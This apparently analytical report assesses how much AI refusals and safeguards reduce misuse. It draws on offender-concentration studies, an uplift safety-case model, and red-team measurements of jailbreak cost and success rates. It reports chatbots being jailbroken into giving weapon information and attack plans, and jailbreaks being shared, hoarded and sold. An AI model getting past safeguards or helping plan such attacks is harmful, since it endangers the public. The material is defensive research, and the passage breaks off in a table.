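The classic study of how crime is concentrated among people followed the 9,945 boys born in 1945 who lived in Philadelphia from their tenth to their eighteenth birthdays. *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort II* (Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio, 1984) summarises its results and repeats it with 13,160 boys born in 1958. The researchers counted each boy's police contacts in official records, whether or not an arrest followed, and called boys with five or more "chronic" offenders. In the first cohort, the 627 chronic offenders, about 6% of the boys, had committed 52% of all the offences.

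Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions*, linked national registers for all 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 who still lived there at 15. They counted convictions for violent crime, excluding sexual offences, from 1973 to 2004. About 3.9% of the population had at least one conviction, and the 1.0% with three or more accounted for 63.2% of all convictions.

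Violent crime looks extremely concentrated when the people who commit most of it are compared with the whole population, because most people would never commit a violent crime. When assessing refusals, the natural comparison is with other offenders.

| Group | Share of offenders | Share of all offences | Share of the most serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, born 1945, five or more police contacts | 18% | 52% | 71% of homicides |
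| Philadelphia, born 1958, five or more police contacts | 23% | 61% | 61% of homicides |
| Sweden, three or more violent convictions | 26% | 63% | 60% of aggravated violence |
| Sweden, eleven or more violent convictions | 3% | 20% | 17% of aggravated violence |

In the last column, concentration does not rise steadily with the seriousness of the crime. In Sweden it is slightly lower for aggravated violence, which includes murder and aggravated assault, than for violence in general. People with only one or two violent convictions had 40.5% of the convictions for aggravated violence. In Philadelphia, Tracy and colleagues found that boys' crimes became only slightly more serious as their records grew, although they had expected the boys to move on to graver crimes. The chance that the next offence would be of a given type also hardly changed, so chronic offenders committed most of the homicides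 mainly because they committed most crimes of all kinds.

Deaths per attack are also more concentrated than offences per person. The most persistent 3% of Swedish violent offenders had 20% of the convictions. With a tail index of 1.4, the deadliest 3% of attacks that kill ten or more people would account for 37% of the deaths from such attacks.

In other studies, too, a small group offended far more than the rest. *Offending Trajectories in Violent Offenders* (2022) followed Swedish men who went to prison for violence between the ages of 18 and 25. They had committed about 27 times as many crimes as a matched group from the general population, and nearly four times as many as the violent offenders in that group who had not been to prison at that age. But the size of the persistent group can vary. In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, Neil and colleagues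 (2021) compared over 1,000 people from Chicago born across a span of 17 years and found that how many became chronic offenders depended on when they came of age.

### What carries over to AI misuse

The Swedish 1% can be identified only in hindsight. After a first violent conviction, 44% of offenders went on to a second, and 59% of those went on to a third. Falk and colleagues calculate that ending every violent career at the third conviction would have prevented 53% of all violent convictions. But their figure includes the first three convictions of people who went on to a fourth, which the intervention would have come too late to prevent. Without those, the share is about 32%. Even a perfect intervention would therefore miss about two thirds of violent convictions if it began only after the third, and waiting for repeat offences is not an option when a single attack could be catastrophic.

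Hindsight also distorts the data on attacks. The relevant measure for refusals is the harm that could be expected from each person in advance, and luck makes actual harm more unequal than expected harm. Lottery winnings are extremely concentrated, even though every ticket had the same expected value. Similarly, a bomb's toll depends on how many people happen to be near it. If each attacker makes one attack, the 1% of attackers with the highest expected harm can't account for a larger share of harm than the deadliest 1% of attacks. The 27% figure for terrorism is therefore closer to a ceiling than to an estimate, at least for people who get as far as a deadly attack.

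The data are also biased in the other direction. As Gill points out, the databases consist almost entirely of attacks that took place, and governments sometimes have reasons not to report the plots they stop. Including everyone whose plans never led to an attack would make harm look more concentrated, since most of them did no harm. They are also the people most like the malicious users in a developer's logs, most of whom want to do something they can't yet do.

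The offender studies provide little evidence about catastrophes because they measure how often people offend, not how much harm a single act causes. Refusals could interrupt a long career of assaults at many points, but the planning of one huge attack at perhaps only a few. States can cause great harm, as wars and NotPetya show, but a commercial model may add little to it because states have experts, secure laboratories and often their own AI models. A lone actor could cause less harm in total, but with a larger share of it due to the commercial model.

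None of the attackers in these data had a capable AI model. Such models could spread responsibility for harm across more people if they help weak attackers more than strong ones, or concentrate it further if they help strong attackers more.

### Capability, intent and persistence

Refusals would be least effective if the same few people had the skill to cause a catastrophe, the wish to do so and the patience to keep trying. In ordinary crime, more persistent offenders seem to be less skilled. In Sweden, 8.6% of people with eleven or more violent convictions had left school with at least one grade missing, compared with 4.3% of those with one or two and 1.0% of non-offenders. About 60% of the most persistent group had a hospital diagnosis of a substance use disorder, compared with 13% of those with one or two convictions. The Philadelphia boys who offended repeatedly also had lower school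 achievement than those who offended once. But this persistence looks more like impulsiveness than the patience to work on a technical project for years, so these findings may be weak evidence about would-be mass killers.

Some evidence from terrorism supports the opposite view. Clauset and colleagues contrast 9/11, which its organisers had apparently been planning since 1996, with the attempted London bombings of 21 July 2005, which seem to have been a hurried imitation of the bombings two weeks before. None of the four main charges exploded, and the police caught all the suspects. Clauset and colleagues also cite Bruce Hoffman's argument that counterterrorism removes terrorists who fail to learn from others' mistakes and leaves the most able at large. Persistence and competence would then go together among those who remain, even if they were unrelated at the start. But Clauset and Woodard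 report that the power-law pattern holds regardless of a terrorist group's size, age or number of earlier attacks, which gives no sign that experienced groups form a distinct class.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the best-documented case of a private group that combined all three traits to some degree. It had thousands of followers, ample money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, and it worked on biological and chemical weapons for about five years. Its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax caused no known deaths. Its attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. These death tolls are close to those of a large conventional bombing.

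Aum's failure may be evidence that biological weapons are too difficult even for rich and determined groups to develop. Aum also closely resembles the user a developer should fear most. It had the intent, money and stamina, but failed because it lacked knowledge and skill, which a capable model might supply.

Other cases show that skill and the wish to kill on a mass scale need not come together. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody, and they do not seem to have intended mass murder. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. Whoever sent them had rare skill or access, but the letters warned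 of anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin, which someone who wanted as many deaths as possible would be unlikely to do. Three cases are too few to establish a correlation between skill and intent.

Many people who have studied would-be attackers think most of them are unskilled. The political scientist John Mueller, who has collected case studies of Islamist plots against the United States since 2001, finds that most of the plotters were incompetent and their schemes often fanciful. The plotters police catch are probably less able than those they miss. Still, if many skilled and patient people were trying to kill thousands, we would expect more attacks on that scale than have been recorded. People capable of such an attack usually have better options, which could plausibly make them less likely to want to carry one out.

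This view deserves considerable weight, and it mostly favors refusals. Someone who puts little effort into a plot will probably put little effort into getting past a model's refusal. If AI made such people dangerous, refusals could remove most of the danger it had added. But if they would have failed even with the model's help, turning them away raises the refusal rate and removes almost no risk. The exceptions are the rare groups that carry on after several failures, as Aum did, and too few are on record to estimate their share of the total risk.

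## Whom does the extra effort of getting past safeguards stop?

A breakable safeguard can still reduce risk if breaking it takes more time than most would-be attackers are willing to spend. The best-developed model of this effect comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, and its collaborators at Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. They present it in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which AISI summarises in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. The example in the paper is for a hypothetical developer worried about novices using an AI assistant to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

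### From persistence to risk

Some people drop a project within days and others keep at it for years. Let T be the time a person will put into an attempt before giving up, and let f(t) be its probability density, which describes how T varies between people. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person puts in time t. With a attempts a year and an average damage of D per success, the expected harm per year is

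R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the chance of success, averaged over how long different people persist.

The developer calculates R for three situations, changing only the success curve. The curve p_none applies if there is no AI assistant, p_pre if there is one without safeguards, and p_post if there is one with safeguards. The uplift that remains despite the safeguards is

U = R_post − R_none

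In at least one version of the paper, the formula for R_none contains p_pre. This is presumably a mistake, because it would make the uplift negative whenever safeguards slowed anyone down.

Experts on the threat estimate T, a, D and p_none. They estimate p_pre with the help of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. The last curve, p_post, follows from p_pre and the evasion cost:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

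Here r is the number of hazardous requests the model has answered so far, and Q is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, so r/Q is the time the work would take without them. E(r) is the total time spent getting past safeguards to obtain those answers. With safeguards, the user reaches the same chance of success, but later. If a project needs 60 answers at one a day, and safeguards add half a day per answer, the user needs 90 days instead of 60.

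The refusal rate doesn't appear in these formulas. A model that refuses 99% of harmful prompts takes little effort to get past if a user can spend an afternoon finding a trick that keeps working. A model that refuses 95% could take much more effort if the user has to find a new trick for every answer.

### How a red team measures the cost

To estimate E(r), the developer hires a red team to attack the system. The team receives requests that a novice would need answered, and the developer records how long the team takes to get usable answers to the first, second and later ones. Team members earn a bonus for succeeding, and none of them should own shares in the company. They may use the internet, other AI models, black markets and a cash budget.

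Most of these choices should make evasion look easier than it is for a real novice. The red team is more skilled and can start with the easiest requests, while a novice needs particular answers in a particular order. The developer estimates the time lost to account bans separately and adds it.

In tests, getting past safeguards has often taken little effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported universal jailbreaks that took AISI's testers between ten minutes and seven hours to find. Those times are for experts finding one method, so a novice could need far longer. But a one-day delay would hardly matter to someone planning a project of several months.

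### The same delay against two kinds of persistence

The effect of a given delay depends on the distribution of T. This report's own example, with invented numbers, shows how. Suppose an attack takes six months of work with an unprotected AI model, safeguards add two months, and an attacker succeeds if and only if they persist long enough.

First, suppose that the time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two months, so the same fraction of the remaining people give up every month. The share who last at least t months is e^(−t/2), which is 5.0% at six months and 1.8% at eight. Safeguards that lengthen an attack from six months to eight therefore cut the number of successful attackers by 63%.

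Now suppose that the time people are willing to work follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of one month and a tail index of 1.5. The share who last at least t months is t^(−1.5), which is 6.8% at six months and 4.4% at eight, a cut of 35%. The same barrier stops a smaller share of people in this case because most of those who have already worked for six months would carry on for much longer.

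| Delay added | Exponential: share who persist | Cut | Pareto: share who persist | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | – | 6.8% | – |
| 2 months | 1.8% | 63% | 4.4% | 35% |
| 6 months | 0.25% | 95% | 2.4% | 65% |
| 12 months | 0.01% | 99.8% | 1.3% | 81% |

The gap widens as the developer tries to stop a larger share of people. Stopping 99% of those who would otherwise have succeeded takes a delay of about nine months in the exponential case and more than ten years in the Pareto case. A developer that observed how many people gave up during a short delay, and assumed that persistence was exponential, could greatly overestimate how many a longer delay would stop.

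But heavy-tailed persistence doesn't always make a barrier weaker. With exponential persistence, a two-month delay stops 63% of the attackers who would otherwise have succeeded, however long the attack takes. With Pareto persistence, the same delay stops 81% of them if the attack takes one month, but only 11% if it takes two years. Delay is therefore least effective against long projects, which probably include most attempts to build a biological weapon, unless the time needed to evade safeguards grows with the project.

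These cuts apply to everyone who succeeds with the model's help, including some who would have succeeded without it. If the same attack took 12 months without AI, 0.25% of people would persist long enough in the exponential case and 2.4% in the Pareto case. Subtracting them leaves the uplift, and the two-month delay removes 67% of it in the exponential case and 54% in the Pareto case. Determined people are still harder to stop, but by less than the raw cuts suggest, because those who would work for a year anyway would have succeeded without the model. A six-month delay would remove all of the uplift in both cases, because the attack would then be no faster with AI than without it.

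There is little direct evidence on which curve is more realistic, and the safety case relies on expert judgement for the distribution. Some attackers persist for months, and Aum Shinrikyo kept going for years. Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in October 2018, began planning that April, according to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*. But case histories like these cover people who carried on, and the shape of the curve depends just as much on how many others lost interest after a week.

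Delay can also help by giving the police more time to notice a plot, which the uplift model leaves out. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied 55 lone-actor terrorists and found that they generally leaked their motives or capabilities, usually months or even years before attacking. If the police uncovered 5% of the surviving plots each month, the two-month delay would cut successful attacks by 41% instead of 35% in the Pareto case. The added chance of detection is the same for patient and impatient attackers, so it matters most where delay alone prevents few attacks.

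### When somebody shares a jailbreak

So far we have assumed that each attacker has to get past the safeguards alone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a universal jailbreak as a "reusable key", and counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can get past the safeguards in roughly the time it takes to find and copy it.

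The safety case includes a "what if" simulation of this. Novices begin attempts at random times throughout the AI assistant's life, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. People who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the speed an unprotected model allows. In the invented example above, if the evasion work is spread evenly, someone four months into the eight-month project has done work that would take three months without safeguards. After the jailbreak, this person needs three more months and finishes in seven months instead of eight.

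The simulation averages many such histories. The estimated annual risk levels off while the safeguards work, climbs when the jailbreak appears, and levels off again at a higher value. With the paper's example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the level the developer has declared acceptable. The developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so in this example it acts in time.

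The three-month figure depends on the chosen inputs, and the paper describes the one-month limit as arbitrary. If a jailbreak let someone cause great harm within days, a month would be far too long. The simulation also assumes the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. That seems optimistic, because a widely publicised jailbreak could attract people who had never considered an attack or had given up on one.

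The month also starts only when the developer learns of the problem. In the safety case, the red team therefore keeps working after release and searches the internet for new methods. Outsiders find jailbreaks too, but they may struggle to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, note that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to such weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign confidentiality agreements. Some publish their findings on social media instead.

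### What sharing does to skill

Getting past a safeguard without help takes some skill with language models. This stops many people, but they can use a jailbreak that someone else has found and shared. In its 2026 draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic scores the effort and skill needed to turn a known technique into an attack separately from how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A jailbreak that took a specialist months to find at first gets the lowest score for ease of obtaining it, then the highest once it is public, even though the model hasn't changed.

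Jailbreaks can be turned into a product within three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reports that a criminal posted six named jailbreak methods on a Russian-language forum on 31 March 2026, and by 21 June was selling the forum's members a hacking tool with the jailbreaks built in. A buyer of such a tool needs money but very little knowledge of how to manipulate a model.

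Sharing within an organisation has a similar effect, because one person who can get past a refusal can get answers for everyone else. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They said that outside trainers had taught selected commanders to use and jailbreak AI models, and that both main factions had set up specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they passed their questions up to their faction's unit, which put them to the models and sent back the answers.

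How much risk a shared jailbreak adds depends on whom the safeguards were stopping. In the earlier example of 990 casual users and ten determined actors, 73% of the risk remained despite refusals when each determined actor could do a thousand times as much harm as a casual user. A jailbreak that let everyone through would then raise the expected harm by a little over a third. When each determined actor could do only ten times as much harm, 8% of the risk remained, and the same jailbreak would multiply the expected harm by 12.

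Sharing jailbreaks would therefore do the most harm where refusals are otherwise most useful, which is when AI could make many people dangerous but those people give up easily. A developer that relies on people giving up should worry more about public jailbreaks than one whose safeguards stopped few people anyway.

Attackers also have reasons to keep a good jailbreak to themselves. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, models someone who has found one and must decide when to use it. The chance that it still works halves every h months, as developers improve their safeguards or someone else reports it. Meanwhile models become more capable, and each doubling of capability, which takes τ months, adds one more unit to the value of misusing them. After a wait of Δ months the expected value is

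2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

This is highest when the wait Δ is h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative. The essay uses a doubling time τ of about 4.3 months, estimated by the research organisation METR. At that pace, waiting is worthwhile if the jailbreak's half-life h is longer than about three months. With a half-life of a year, the best wait is about 13 months.

Hoarding a jailbreak limits how many people can use it, so access still depends on skill. But the attacks developers see may then be weaker than the ones that exist, so a red team's estimate of E(r) could look well supported by experience until someone decides a new model is worth using their best method on.

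### Groups, deterrence and linked attempts

According to the safety case, some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but a developer can compensate with cautious inputs. This works better for some assumptions than for others.

The restriction to novices is the hardest to defend. An organised group can have one member work on the jailbreak while others buy equipment, so two months of evasion work may add nothing to the length of the project. The group can also reuse the jailbreak. If ten projects shared one two-month effort equally, each would lose only six days, and the cut would drop from 63% to 10% in the exponential case and from 35% to 5% in the Pareto case. In Juelich's study, former Boko Haram members described refusals as manageable, saying that trained users asked outside trainers for help when a model refused and switched accounts if the platform blocked one. The study shows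 that a red team of competing individuals is a poor stand-in for an organised group, but it doesn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's attacks or test whether the group's methods work on the latest safeguards.

Another assumption is that users make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, and spend the extra time needed to get past the safeguards on each one. A sensible user would skip the requests that take the most extra time and find those answers elsewhere. The true delay is then shorter than E(r), so this assumption favours the developer unless the red team's curve is pessimistic enough to offset it. Counting only the user's time also favours the developer, because a user with money can buy a jailbreak.

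The number of attempts, a, is also fixed, but in practice it may depend on the safeguards, as it does in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026). In this Stackelberg game, the defender first chooses how much to invest in finding weaknesses and repairing damage. The attacker then chooses how much effort to make, given the cost of effort. Above a certain cost, the attacker doesn't attack, and the defender gains nothing by spending more. Faster repair also discourages the attacker, because a break-in is worth less if it won't last. In one comparison, allowing the defender to invest in faster repair cut the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10.

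If attackers behave like this, a modest barrier can stop far more people than either curve in the worked example implies, because many never start. This seems to describe fraudsters and ransomware gangs fairly well, since they compare the likely profit with other ways of making money. It is a worse fit for someone who wants mass death for its own sake. Such a person may still choose the easiest method, but extra effort is less likely to make them give up. The number of attempts could also rise, since capable attackers who ignore today's models may become interested in stronger ones.

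Real attempts are not independent either. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* examines copycat effects after that shooting, and Schuurman and colleagues found that most lone actors kept up social ties, so even people who attack alone may learn from others. These links make clusters of attacks more likely, which a yearly average doesn't show. They don't bias the formula for R, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are independent.

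### If the most persistent would do the most damage

The uplift model uses a single average, D, for the damage per success. As with the assisted share, an unweighted average is enough only if damage is unrelated to persistence. If people who are willing to work longer also cause more damage, the formula overstates how much damage the delay prevents.

If damage in the worked example is proportional to the total time a person is willing to invest, the two-month delay removes 54% of the expected harm in the exponential case instead of 63%, and 13% in the Pareto case instead of 35%. Weighting each person by time invested lowers the effective index of the Pareto distribution from 1.5 to 0.5, so (6/8)^0.5, or 87%, of the harm remains. If damage rose with the 1.5th power of time or faster, the total would be infinite unless there were a limit on the damage the worst possible attack could do.

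The result is less discouraging if time spent getting past safeguards leaves less time for making the attack more harmful. Someone prepared to spend 20 months would then have only 18 left for that work. So the delay weakens even the attackers it doesn't stop, and the cuts become 63% and 21%.

It is uncertain whether damage rises with determination. *Identifying risk factors for Jihadist terrorist offenders committing homicide* compares male jihadists in Europe who committed homicide-related crimes with others who committed different terrorist offences. It found planning or preparation in 91% of the first group and 50% of the second. But the first group had only 21 members, and a terrorist killing nearly always requires some planning. The study also recorded whether people planned, but not for how long. Most of the lone actors Schuurman and colleagues studied were not highly lethal, although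 many had given signs of their intentions long before.

Time probably makes some difference, since somebody who gives up after a weekend can't build anything complicated. The size of the effect matters more than its direction, but these studies don't measure it. A cautious developer could estimate D separately for people who persist for weeks, months and years, and give the last group more weight.

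### Attacks that need only a few answers

The uplift model suits projects in which a user needs many answers over weeks or months. It counts a project as an attempt only if the person spends at least two weeks on it, and it assumes that novices gain little from asking more than a fixed number of questions a day. Under those conditions, the effort of getting past safeguards can add up, bans can interrupt the work, and the developer has time to fix a weakness.

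None of this helps much if a few answers are enough. Someone who needs three answers, and spends half a day getting past the safeguards for each, loses a day and a half. The paper accepts that its argument is hard to make for threats of this kind, and it leaves threats that unfold too quickly for a developer to respond as an open question. Some cyberattacks may need only a few answers, since one serious software flaw can be enough to break into many systems. It is also hard to write a set of test requests that covers a threat with many different routes to harm.

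The paper calls the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though its designers still consider it better than no model. Cautious inputs protect against underestimating the risk, but enough of them could make almost any release look unacceptable. AISI presents the approach as one path among several. A developer could instead try to show that its model is too weak to add serious risk even without safeguards. Society could also prepare for misuse, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers do. In the formula, such preparation lowers p or D without changing the effort needed to get past safeguards, so it would protect against patient attackers as well as impatient ones.

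## How hard are current safeguards to get past?

In the uplift model, a safeguard's effect depends on its evasion cost, the time or money a user needs to get past it. A few tests measure this directly, in hours of expert work or in dollars. Most report only the share of attacks that succeed, which is easier to collect but a poorer guide to how many people a model would help.

### Hours of expert work

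The UK AI Security Institute has been testing the safeguards of leading models since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For each model, an expert posing as an attacker looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse. This took ten minutes for the earlier model, because a publicly known weakness still worked, and more than seven hours for the later one, which required a jailbreak nobody had used before. The two results match the ends of the range that Davies reported.

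The fortyfold rise in hours probably understates the change. Anyone who can search the internet might repeat the ten-minute attack, but few people could invent a new jailbreak, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. But the comparison covers only two models, in one of the best-defended fields. AISI attributes the progress to better safety training, real-time monitoring by classifiers and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Companies introduced these over the same period, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

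Progress elsewhere has been slower. AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak the same model on topics other than biology, and even within a topic some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Some recent models could still be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods, and open-weight models are especially hard to protect. More capable models were not much harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The effort a company puts into its defences seems to matter most. At the time of reporting, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

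OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest yet. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. Six hours is close to the earlier figure for biology, which suggests that cybersecurity safeguards have been catching up with those for biology.

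### The price of a random search

An attacker with no talent for jailbreaking can still try known methods in bulk. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated what this would cost. Working with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. Experts put together another 500. In July 2026, the team tested both sets on four models, using harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The table counts the attacks that were universal in at least one field.

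| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower limits. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and a search at that rate would be expensive but could succeed. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains, all the costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find rather than its market price.

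Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini the figures were 2% and 46%. The experts mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, only more efficiently. Protection also varied by field within a single model. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as weak as Grok 4.3 in the other four fields.

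Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which AISI broke in six hours. OpenAI's updates may have closed the gap that AISI used, but Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, although skilled human testers routinely adapt theirs. A score of zero on their leaderboard is therefore good evidence that a model resists people who copy known methods, but much weaker evidence that it resists people who can develop their own.

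### Refusal training with and without classifiers

All these tests measured whatever mix of defences each model had. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by the technology company Cisco, comes closer to measuring refusal training alone, because it leaves out the content filters and standing instructions of finished products. The researchers sent 15 commercial models 2,006 single prompts each. They also ran 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could respond to a refusal.

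| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Attacks in conversation that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe on single prompts, but in conversation, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its rate in conversation by about half, from 88% to 43%. The two columns come from different sets of attacks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of persistence. All three of Amazon's models did better in conversation than on single prompts, which would make no sense if the conversations were just the same attacks with more attempts.

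*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. That result is worrying in itself. The headline gives success rates of up to 88%, but this is probably not the success rate for biological weapons on any model. It matches the rate Conley and Chang found for Grok, which is not one of those three chatbots, across topics that included profanity and hate speech. Cisco also chose its prompts to be difficult.

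Other tests also show that refusals fail more often under attack than in ordinary use. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, found that none of 39 systems scored better on safety under attempted jailbreaks than without them.

The cleanest evidence on what classifiers add is an early 2025 Anthropic test of one model with and without them. The test used 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical, biological and similar weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet let 86% through with only its refusal training, and 4.4% got through when classifiers also screened its inputs and outputs. Refusal training therefore stopped about one in seven of these prompts, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest. Because the prompts were all jailbreaks, the test understates how often refusal training turns away people who ask directly.

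Anthropic also invited people to attack the system. In a private trial, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version and found no universal jailbreak, but that version also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then ran a week-long public trial of a more practical version, on which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours, an average of 11 each. Four of them, about 1%, got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one with a universal jailbreak. This result is unusual because it gives the share of people who succeeded, in this case among self-selected jailbreakers. It supports the view that classifiers make evasion take much more effort.

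### Covert tests of finished products

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each chatbot produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. Two plans were for bombings meant to kill many people, and two were for attacks on the electrical grid. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing, removing text or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them all with common methods. GAO judged the plans feasible after doing its own research, surveilling the sites and interviewing experts.

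The companies accept that people can extract dangerous information from their products but dispute some of GAO's conclusions. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), they objected that GAO had no control group to show what a search engine would have provided, and said they had strengthened their safeguards since May. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that it moderates paid American accounts like GAO's differently because they carry less risk. One chatbot locked GAO's account, but only after supplying the information.

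The missing control group is a serious weakness because only uplift matters. GAO says that the information wasn't new and that the chatbots helped by assembling it in hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, the safeguards barely reduced the uplift in planning, since the 12 hours covered both getting past them and producing the plan. But planning is only part of an attack, and developers have not concentrated their defences on bombings and shootings. Timm and colleagues note that most of that effort has gone into guarding against biological weapons and cyberattacks. GAO's result is therefore a fair measure of how well the finished products resist helping someone plan a conventional attack, but a poor guide to how they would respond to someone trying to make a pathogen.

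Some chatbots' safeguards took almost no effort to get past. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots in late 2025 by simulating users planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that about 75% of responses gave practical help. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, while Perplexity helped in every case. Much of this help was probably also available from a search engine.

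### From attacks to attackers

A success rate per request can be much higher or lower than the assisted share. It can be lower because attackers retry. Even Cisco's rates for conversations measure the share of attacks that succeeded. Conversations had nearly five attacks each on average, so the share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded was probably higher.

The success rate measured in testing can overstate how often attackers would get past safeguards, because testers are more skilled than most would-be attackers. This skill gap matters less when a novice can copy or buy an expert's method.

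A model that complies with a harmful request may still give an answer that is wrong or that a novice can't follow, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that its measure of compliance doesn't capture either problem. But these problems reduce the risk less than they used to. Answers obtained with the universal jailbreaks AISI found were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. In a separate study, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those using advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those using only the internet. The study tested only written protocols, so a novice could still fail in the laboratory.

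Because these errors run in opposite directions, no simple correction turns a success rate into an assisted share.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A model with a perfect benchmark score may still fail after release, because a benchmark has hundreds or thousands of prompts and people send popular models billions a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million requests would almost never show up in testing but would happen many times a day in use.

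*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such failures from a small sample. A model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt, so a prompt it refused once might work on another try. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. A pass-or-fail test would record 1,000 refusals as identical, but the prompts' elicitation probabilities show how close some of them came to working.

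The method uses only the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. It converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plots the score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of record-sized values, the points should fall close to a straight line for many kinds of distribution. Extending the line gives an estimate for the best prompt in a much larger sample. If pₙ is the elicitation probability of the best of n prompts, a straight line means that

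−ln pₙ = C × n^(−k)

where C and k come from the fit.

As an invented example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million attempts and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln p by two thirds, where p is the best prompt's chance of working on a single attempt.

| Prompts | Chance that the best one works on a single attempt |
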